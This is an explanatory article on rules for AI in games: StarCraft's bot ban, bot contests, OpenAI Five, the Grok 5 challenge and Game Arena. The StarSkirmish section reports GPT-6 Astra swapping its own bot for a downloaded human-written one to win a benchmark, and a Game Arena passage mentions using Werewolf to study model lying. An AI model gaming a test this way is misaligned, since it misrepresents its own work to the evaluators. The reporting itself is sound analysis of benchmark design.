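StarCraft apparently did not change its rules because of AI. Blizzard banned bots years before AlphaStar, and neither Blizzard nor any professional league is known to have changed a rule in response to it. Contests between bots have their own rules, which restrict computing time and copying but usually not speed.

### Blizzard's ban on bots

Unlike chess and Go, StarCraft has an owner, Blizzard, whose licence players have to accept. Under the March 2024 version, Blizzard can revoke the licence of anyone who makes, uses or advertises a bot, meaning software that automates play and is not "expressly authorized" by Blizzard. The licence also forbids unauthorised programs that read information from the game. Blizzard treats botting as a serious violation and can ban an account for it immediately and permanently.

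Blizzard's *Anti-cheating Agreement*, last updated in February 2016, already called botting a "gross and serious violation". By then the company had spent years fighting bot makers in court, chiefly over its online role-playing game World of Warcraft, where bots could collect valuable items unattended. One bot maker, MDY, argued that people who had bought the game had a right to run its software (Esports Legal News, 2025). In 2010 an American appeals court ruled that players held only a licence, and that MDY had broken the law by helping them get around Warden, Blizzard's cheat-detection program. But the court treated botting itself as a breach of contract, not of copyright.

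The German company Bossland argued that people who bought the game on a disc hadn't known about the terms. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected this argument because buying the software and registering to play online were separate steps.

### Permission for AlphaStar

The licence allows programs that Blizzard approves. In November 2016 Blizzard and Google promised to help researchers train AI on StarCraft (Morris, 2016, *Google and Blizzard Will Help Researchers Use Starcraft to Train Artificial Intelligence*). The programming interface, released in August 2017, lets a program start a game, read its state and give orders without a mouse or keyboard. Researchers and hobbyists could then run StarCraft II bots on their own computers, but the interface didn't give the bots access to the public ladder.

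DeepMind needed a separate arrangement for its anonymous ladder test. In July 2019, Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* announced that players in Europe could opt in through a pop-up window in the game and change their answer at any time.

This exception covered one company's program for a short test. Blizzard didn't have to rewrite its ban, because the ban applies only to software it hasn't authorised.

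### Balance patches

Blizzard's stated reasons for recent StarCraft II patches concern how the game plays for people. It changes the game far more often than FIDE changes chess, so it could easily have altered it in response to AlphaStar. Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.11 Patch Notes* credit the changes to professionals, tournament organisers, content creators and people who modify the game. In a later patch, the game's community Balance Council aimed first to weaken defensive styles of play, according to the *StarCraft II 5.0.14 PTR Patch Notes*.

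A much bigger change came in May 2026, when Blizzard cut the number of starting workers from 12 to 8. Blizzard wanted the patch to lengthen the early and middle game and keep players competitive on one to three bases for longer, according to its *StarCraft II 5.0.16 PTR Patch Notes*. Many players disliked it. Kicevski (2026) reports in *Most of StarCraft II's 2026 Balance Overhaul Is Being Reversed* that by October Blizzard was testing a patch that reversed most of the changes.

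These patches came years after AlphaStar's matches, so they don't rule out that AlphaStar had some influence on the game in 2019. Tournament rulebooks are harder to generalise about, because each organiser writes its own. Blizzard's licence for small community tournaments mentions AI, but apparently in a list of prohibited sponsors that also includes cryptocurrency businesses.

### Why StarCraft didn't need new rules

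Blizzard's existing rules already covered players who let a program like AlphaStar play for them. The company can ban the software, look for it on players' computers and close their accounts. FIDE can't stop anyone from owning a chess engine, so it has to keep engines away from the board.

But a ban isn't enough, as the World of Warcraft cases show. The lack of a strong public program probably mattered more. Anyone can download Stockfish for free, whereas DeepMind never released AlphaStar. DI-star is public, but it plays only one of the three races.

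A program's help is also harder to use in real time in StarCraft than in chess. A chess cheat may need only one move, which an accomplice can signal by standing in the right place. A StarCraft player who was told how to win a battle would still have to carry out dozens of precise actions in a few seconds. To benefit much from a program's skill in battle, the player would have to let the program control the units, which is ordinary botting.

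Strategic advice is easier to pass on. A warning that the opponent is building invisible units could decide a game, but fog of war makes that information hard to get. An accomplice watching an undelayed broadcast could supply it without AI. If someone released a program as strong as AlphaStar, it would therefore threaten the online ladder more than live events, where officials can watch a player's hands.

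### Contests between bots

Programmers have held StarCraft bot contests since 2010, mostly in Brood War, the 1998 expansion of the original game. AIIDE, an academic conference on AI and digital entertainment, hosts the longest-running one. The Student StarCraft AI Tournament began in 2011 as coursework at a university in Bratislava. It later opened to everyone but kept a separate division for bots written by individual students, to give them a chance of winning. Its 2017–18 edition had 78 entrants, according to *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*, by Čertický, Churchill and colleagues. For the rest of the year, the organizers run a ladder and stream the games live.

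These contests depend on BWAPI, an unofficial interface that reads and writes the game's memory. Its makers reverse-engineered Brood War to create it, a practice Blizzard's current licence forbids. The *2023 Rules* that GIST, a Korean university, wrote for a similar contest at the IEEE Conference on Games warn entrants that Blizzard might ban them from its online service for running the software. Blizzard still seems to tolerate the contests.

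StarCraft II bots have their own ladder, AI Arena, where volunteers run games through the official interface. AIIDE looked into switching to StarCraft II, but Churchill explains in *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* that the newer interface lacked functions his contest needed. The 2026 contest still uses Brood War, according to AIIDE.

The table compares AIIDE's 2011 rules, published as *Revised Rules*, with GIST's, which are based on later AIIDE rules.

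| | AIIDE, 2011 | Conference on Games, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Target for each frame | 42 milliseconds | 42 milliseconds |
| Frames over 55 milliseconds that lose the game | 200 | 320 |
| Frames over 1 second that lose the game | 10 | 10 |
| Frames over 10 seconds that lose the game | 2 | 1 |
| Files stored between rounds | Deleted | Kept |
| Source code | Published | Published |
| APM limit | None | None |

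A frame is one step of the game. At the speed people play, each frame lasts 42 milliseconds, so an hour has about 85,700 frames. A bot that meets the target can keep up with that speed. The organisers run games faster when the bots allow it, because more games give more reliable results.

### Why there is no APM limit

A bot that gave orders to 20 units on every frame would reach more than 28,000 APM. Neither set of rules explains why this is allowed, but it is probably because both players are programs, so neither is held back by a human body. Finding good uses for all those actions is also part of the programmers' task. The time limit per frame restricts how long a bot can compute.

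Even with unlimited speed, these bots aren't superhuman. According to the website of the 2024 AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition, the best human players were still better than the bots.

The rules are much stricter about what a bot can see and which bugs it can use. GIST disqualifies any bot that switches off the fog of war. It permits eight well-known tricks, such as stacking flying units on top of each other, and bans all other exploits, including one that makes Terran buildings slide along the ground.

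### Learning between games

In 2011 AIIDE's organisers deleted each bot's files between rounds. They had wanted to let bots learn about their opponents, but the order of the games would have given some bots more information than others. In 2012 they solved this by making new files available only after every bot had played every other bot on a map.

Churchill's own UAlbertaBot used its stored results to choose between three openings. For each one, it calculated

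w/n + √(2 ln N/n)

where n is the number of times it had used the opening against that opponent, w is the number of wins and N is the total number of games. Suppose one opening has won 8 of 14 games and another 1 of 3. The first scores 1.21 and the second 1.71, so the bot tries the second again despite its worse record. As in AlphaGo's search, the formula favours options that the program has rarely tried.

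UAlbertaBot's win rate rose from 60% to 68.6% during the tournament. But two of its three openings were badly written, and Churchill calculated that it would have finished second instead of third if it had always used the other one.

Learning made more difference in 2017. Iron, a bot that didn't learn, led AIIDE's contest for most of its 110 rounds. ZZZKBot and PurpleWave, which did learn, overtook it around round 85. ZZZKBot finished first, winning 83.1% of its games, while Iron won 81.5%.

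### Copying other bots

AIIDE has required entrants to publish their source code since 2011. Churchill says the rule was meant to let newcomers start from a working bot, let organisers look for cheating without watching thousands of games, and let each year's bots build on the last. It helped keep away at least one strong team, the makers of Overmind, which had won in 2010. They didn't want to publish their code, though they also knew that early attacks beat Overmind easily.

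StarCraft contests encourage programmers to borrow code openly, whereas chess authorities punished Rybka's author for borrowing without acknowledgment. GIST lets entrants copy another bot if its licence allows it and they change the bot's logic or add their own. They must list what they used on the entry form. *Steamhammer*, a bot updated for AIIDE 2026, is openly based on UAlbertaBot. MIT Technology Review reported that a Chinese team finished in AIIDE's top three in 2018 after spending six weeks adapting existing code.

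This makes sense for a contest meant to improve StarCraft bots. "Significant" changes are hard to define, but the organisers have the source code and can compare it.

### StarSkirmish

In autumn 2026, language models began competing to write the bots. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each model one hour to write a Protoss bot for Brood War in C++. The model could play practice games against human-written bots, read reports on those games and improve its code. In the first results, on 26 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly tied for first.

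On 2 October viewers watched the same two models compete live, alongside a human-written bot called Pluto. Astra's bot kept losing. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that Astra then downloaded Stardust, one of the strongest bots available, written by Bruce Nielsen in 2020, and replaced its own bot with it. *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) reports only that Astra tried to make the swap. McPheeters, who runs StarSkirmish, restored Astra's earlier code so that the run would not be "contaminated", and let it continue.

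The task was to build a bot, so using Stardust defeated the purpose even if the instructions didn't specifically forbid downloads. Kotzer's headline attributes the swap to frustration, but the reports don't establish why Astra made the swap.

A few hours later, McPheeters said Astra could now beat top bots. Astra did much worse in the next benchmark, although it may have had more than an hour at the live event. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), published on 15 October, ranked Astra first among nine models, but it won only 7% of its games (about 19 of 270) against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain.

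The new version also turned off the models' web tools and gave them no other internet access. McPheeters doesn't say whether the Astra incident prompted this, but it is the obvious remedy. Older contests kept bots off the internet during games but let their programmers download whatever they liked. In StarSkirmish, the competing models write the bots, so the restriction has to apply while they write them too.

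Blocking the internet may not stop a language model from copying existing bots, because contest organisers have published bots' source code since 2011 and the model could have learned some of it in training. StarSkirmish therefore also needs a rule that each bot must be the model's own work, apart from the demonstration bots and code libraries it receives at the start. The organiser could enforce this by comparing the finished code with known bots' code, but it would still be hard to decide how much similarity is too much.

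## What do AI developers test with games now?

AI developers now mostly use games to compare general-purpose models, even though specialised programs play most of those games far better. Other contests test how well a program can play within human limits, how little computing power it needs, or how closely it can imitate a person.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five, in which each player controls one "hero" and each team tries to destroy the main building in the other's base. OpenAI trained its bot, OpenAI Five, for ten months from June 2018. Five copies of one neural network each controlled a hero. The network learned by playing against itself, and it played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

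OpenAI Five lost both its games against professional players at The International, the Dota 2 world championship, in August 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning champions, 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the first time an AI system had beaten world champions at an esport.

However, the match used a reduced version of the game. The teams chose from 17 heroes instead of the usual 117, and OpenAI had removed several items that let a player control extra units. Simple scripts written by people also controlled some of the bot's behavior, such as the order in which it bought items.

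Restricting the heroes mattered because choosing them is a large part of professional Dota 2. With 17 heroes there are about 4.9 million ways to pick two teams of five, and with 117 there are about 22 quadrillion. OG could not use its knowledge of the other 100 heroes, while OpenAI Five had practised with the 17 for months.

Like AlphaStar in December 2018, OpenAI Five received data directly from the game. It saw everything visible to its team at once, whereas a person has to click around the map. Berner and colleagues did not believe that this gave it a significant advantage. They put its average reaction time at 217 milliseconds, against about 250 for a typical person responding to something they see, a difference of only one frame of the game. However, Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) recalls that OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, complained after the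 match about a machine that could "out-reflex you over and over".

Two wins are weak evidence that OpenAI Five was the better player, but OpenAI also let the public play against it for four days that April. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. That total includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, often because they were losing and sometimes before play had properly begun. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0%.

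This was a better test for weaknesses than AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games, because people knew what they were facing and could try again. Twenty-nine teams won 42 games between them. But most of the players were not professionals, and they had only four days to study the AI.

OpenAI Five was also far from the limit of its method. OpenAI trained a second version from scratch, using the final settings and about a fifth of the computing power. After two months, it won more than 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG.

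### The Grok 5 challenge

On 25 November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a 2026 match between Grok 5, a general-purpose model from his company xAI, and the best human team at League of Legends. Like Dota 2, League of Legends is a game between two teams of five. Musk's terms dealt with the main complaints about OpenAI Five and AlphaStar.

| Term | OpenAI Five against OG | AlphaStar on the ladder | Grok 5, as proposed |
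|---|---|---|---|
| View | Data on everything its team could see | Full data on enemy units only inside a movable view | A camera, with normal human eyesight |
| Reactions | 217 ms on average | About 110 ms of processing, plus waits averaging 370 ms | No faster than an average person |
| Speed | At most 7.5 actions a second for each hero | At most 22 actions in five seconds | No faster than an average person |
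| Preparation | Ten months of self-play | Human replays, then 44 days of league training | Reading and experimenting, without training on game data |

The biggest difference from AlphaStar is that Grok would have to recognise the units from an image, and do it quickly. General-purpose models often take seconds or minutes to answer a hard question, and a fight in League of Legends can be over by then.

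The preparation rule would be the hardest to enforce. A general-purpose model has probably already been trained on thousands of guides to League of Legends. "Experimenting" could also mean ten practice games or ten million, and ten million would be much the same as the training the rule is meant to exclude. A useful agreement would have to set a maximum number of practice games.

The speed limits may also be stricter than a fair test needs, since professionals react and click faster than average people.

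Sheep Esports noted that the date, detailed conditions and opponents were undecided. The Korean team T1, the reigning world champions, replied on social media that they were ready. The match does not appear to have taken place by early December 2026.

### Chess in 64 kilobytes

In late 2024, FIDE and Google launched a contest for chess programs that need very little hardware. The Efficient Chess AI Challenge ran on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, with a $50,000 prize fund. Each program could be no larger than 64 kilobytes and could use only five megabytes of memory and one processor core, according to a summary in the forum thread *FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge*.

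Stockfish's neural network alone takes up tens of megabytes. A contestant could use a much smaller one of the same type. It would have one input for each of the 12 kinds of chess piece, counting the colours separately, on each of the 64 squares, or 768 in total. If the first layer has 64 units, it needs 768 × 64 = 49,152 numbers. At one byte each, these fill 48 kilobytes and leave only 16 kilobytes for the rest of the program.

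The memory limit is just as tight. Engines save the positions they have analysed to avoid repeating the work. If each position takes 16 bytes, four megabytes hold about 260,000 of them, and an engine examining a million positions a second could fill that space in about a quarter of a second. Stockfish had about 250 times as much memory for this in its first match against AlphaZero.

FIDE says each team could submit up to five bots a day but could keep only two active. Bots played others with similar ratings. Entries closed on 11 February 2025.

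Even under these limits, a well-written engine would probably beat any human. But the bots played only each other, so developers competed to write the strongest small program. Developers who enter TCEC have little reason to save memory, because its machines are powerful.

### Language models at the chessboard

Kaggle and Google DeepMind opened Game Arena in August 2025 to compare how well general-purpose language models play games they weren't built for. Google's launch post, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, acknowledged that Stockfish or AlphaZero would beat every such model "without a doubt".

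The models received the position as text. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the main rules for the opening exhibition:

- A model could not use outside tools, including chess engines.
- It did not get a list of legal moves.
- After an illegal move it had three more attempts, and if they all failed, it lost the game.
- It had up to 60 minutes for each move.

The ban on tools is essential because a model that could download Stockfish could use its moves instead of playing chess itself. GPT-6 Astra similarly replaced its own StarCraft bot with one written by a person in StarSkirmish.

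The rule on illegal moves is more debatable, because it makes the test measure both how well a model keeps track of the pieces and how well it chooses moves. A person who can see the board keeps track of the pieces with almost no effort. Still, a model that can't tell where its pieces are doesn't understand the position, and three retries allow for the occasional slip. Game Arena also records how often each model needs to retry, which helps to separate errors in tracking the pieces from poor choices of move.

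Eight models entered the exhibition. OpenAI's o3 won each of its three matches 4–0, including the final against xAI's Grok 4, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. The Spectator's *llm chess* called the quality of play "woeful", but noted that most games at least ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves.

Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) reported estimated human ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4, based on a larger set of games with at least 40 between each pair of models. TCEC expects engines to be rated at least 3000. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes calibrating the chess ratings with games against weakened versions of Stockfish, using a scale from CCRL, the engine testing group. The human ratings are rough because that scale comes from games between engines,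 and ratings from different pools of players are hard to compare.

By February 2026 two Google models led the chess ratings. Game Arena sets the weakest model's rating to zero, so these numbers show only the differences between the models:

| Model | Company | Game Arena chess rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Google | 1325 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Google | 1297 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 1009 |
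| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 933 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 773 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | xAI | 632 |
| GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | 525 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 236 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 189 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 122 |

Gemini 3 Pro's 316-point lead over o3 corresponds to an expected score of about 86%. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used Stockfish to evaluate the games and found that the models were roughly level in the opening, but the gap between them widened in the middlegame. One likely reason is that models can memorize standard openings, which are common on the internet, while most middlegame positions are new.

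*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes the platform as independent, but Kelly is a product manager at Google DeepMind, Google owns Kaggle, and Google's models came first and second. Nothing suggests that the results are wrong, but these ties give outsiders a reason to check them. They can do so to some extent because Google has published the code that runs the games.

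### From chess to ten games

Google added poker and the party game Werewolf to Game Arena in February 2026 because both involve hidden information. In Werewolf, eight players talk and vote on whom to eliminate. Two are secretly werewolves and have to deceive the other six, who have to find them. Google also wants to use the game to study how well models lie and detect lies. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the first Werewolf rankings as well.

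Luck is a serious problem in poker. Game Arena reduces it by having each pair of models play every deal twice, with the seats and cards swapped. Suppose model A gets two aces and wins 60 chips, and model B then wins 90 with the same aces. The good cards have helped both models, and B is 30 chips ahead. This method doesn't remove luck completely, so each pair plays 20,000 hands.

The poker rules also test whether a model can adapt to its opponent. The hands come in batches of 100. After each hand, both players see all the cards, including those normally kept hidden, and the model can consult the full history of the batch. This makes it easier to learn an opponent's habits, but also makes the game rather different from the poker people play.

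*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, November 2026) describes a suite of ten games: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action, poker, Dark Hex, a bargaining game, a word association game and a coin game. The last two are for teams, so a model has to cooperate with a copy of itself.

One ranking combines the ten games, counting each equally however many times the models play it. Suppose one model beats another in 60% of 10,000 games of Four in a Row and 40% of 500 games of chess. Plomecka and colleagues' method rates the two models as equal, whereas adding up all the games would give the first model a score of 59%.

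Running so many games is expensive, so the organisers stop scheduling a pairing once they are fairly sure which model is better. They calculate their confidence as

q = Φ(|d|/√V)

where d is the estimated difference in skill between two models, V is the variance of that estimate, and Φ is the same bell-curve function as in AlphaStar's ladder ratings. If d is 0.3 and √V is 0.4, q is about 0.77, and the two models play the full number of games. If d is 0.8, q is about 0.98. That is above the threshold of 0.95, so the organisers reduce the number of games still to be played. This saved about 62% of the games that they would otherwise have run.

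### Playing like a person

For most people, an opponent that never makes mistakes isn't much fun or much help. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) presents the Maia chess models, which are designed to predict the move that a person of a given strength would play, including bad moves.

The researchers trained nine versions of Maia, for Lichess ratings from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million human games each. Maia uses the same kind of neural network as Leela but doesn't search ahead, since searching would find moves that people miss. Maia correctly predicted about half the moves made by players near the rating it was trained on. Stockfish, even when limited to a shallow search, matched about a third to two-fifths of people's moves.

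Maia can predict people's moves well without playing like a typical person. Suppose 40% of players at some level find the right move in a position, and the rest split evenly between three mistakes. The right move is Maia's best prediction, so if it always plays its best prediction, it never makes the mistakes and plays better than the people it learned from. If it instead chose moves at random in the same proportions as people do, it would make mistakes as often as they do, but it would predict a particular person's move only 28% of the time instead of 40%.

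A later version, Maia-2, replaced the nine models with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. Maia is judged by how well it predicts human moves, not by whether it wins, so a version that plays better chess could predict those moves less accurately.

### What skill at a game shows

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a program's skill at a game reveals little about its general ability. People learn chess with a mind that can also learn other things, so we tend to assume that a good chess player is clever. A chess program doesn't need such a mind, because its developers can give it skill by building in their own knowledge or by letting it practise for the equivalent of thousands of years.

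Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. In a much simplified form, a task adds to a system's score in proportion to

skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

where the difficulty of generalising is how far the task differs from what the system has already met. If two programs reach the same level at a new game, and one needed 100 practice games while the other needed ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure. Chollet defines these quantities in terms of information that nobody can calculate exactly, so the formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests than as a way to score them.

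OpenAI Five was one of Chollet's examples. It needed an enormous amount of practice to learn a version of Dota 2 with a small fraction of the game's heroes, and nothing it learned would have helped it play chess.

Google replies that games have clear results and become harder as the opponents improve. Both are advantages over other tests. A model can memorise the answers to a fixed set of questions, and human judges may prefer a long or flattering answer to a correct one, but the rules of chess determine who wins. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis called Game Arena an "objective & evergreen benchmark".

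It is doubtful that all of the games will stay "evergreen". Checkers is a draw with perfect play, and the first player can always win Four in a Row. Once two models play either game perfectly, more matches can't rank one above the other. Chess would have the same problem much later, as TCEC and correspondence chess already do.

Google's reply also doesn't answer Chollet's main objection. A clear result shows which model is better at chess, but not what else that model is better at. The February 2026 ratings suggest that it may not be better at much else. GPT-5.2 came out about eight months after o3 and was better at most other tasks, but no better at chess. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the best models at programming, but its expected score against Gemini 3 Pro at chess was close to zero.

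Using ten games partly solves this problem, because a model can't do well overall by being good at just one. Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 researchers to rate how much each game relies on six abilities, such as planning, spatial reasoning and understanding other players, to make sure the games covered all six. But these ratings describe what people think a game requires, and a model may succeed in some other way. The games are also fixed and mostly well known, so a developer could train a model on all ten.

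Unfamiliar games would be a better test of Chollet's idea, and ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded to run tests based on it, now uses them. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into small interactive games that it has not seen before. The model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows the cost of running each model alongside its score, because on Chollet's view an answer found by brute force is worth less than one found cheaply.
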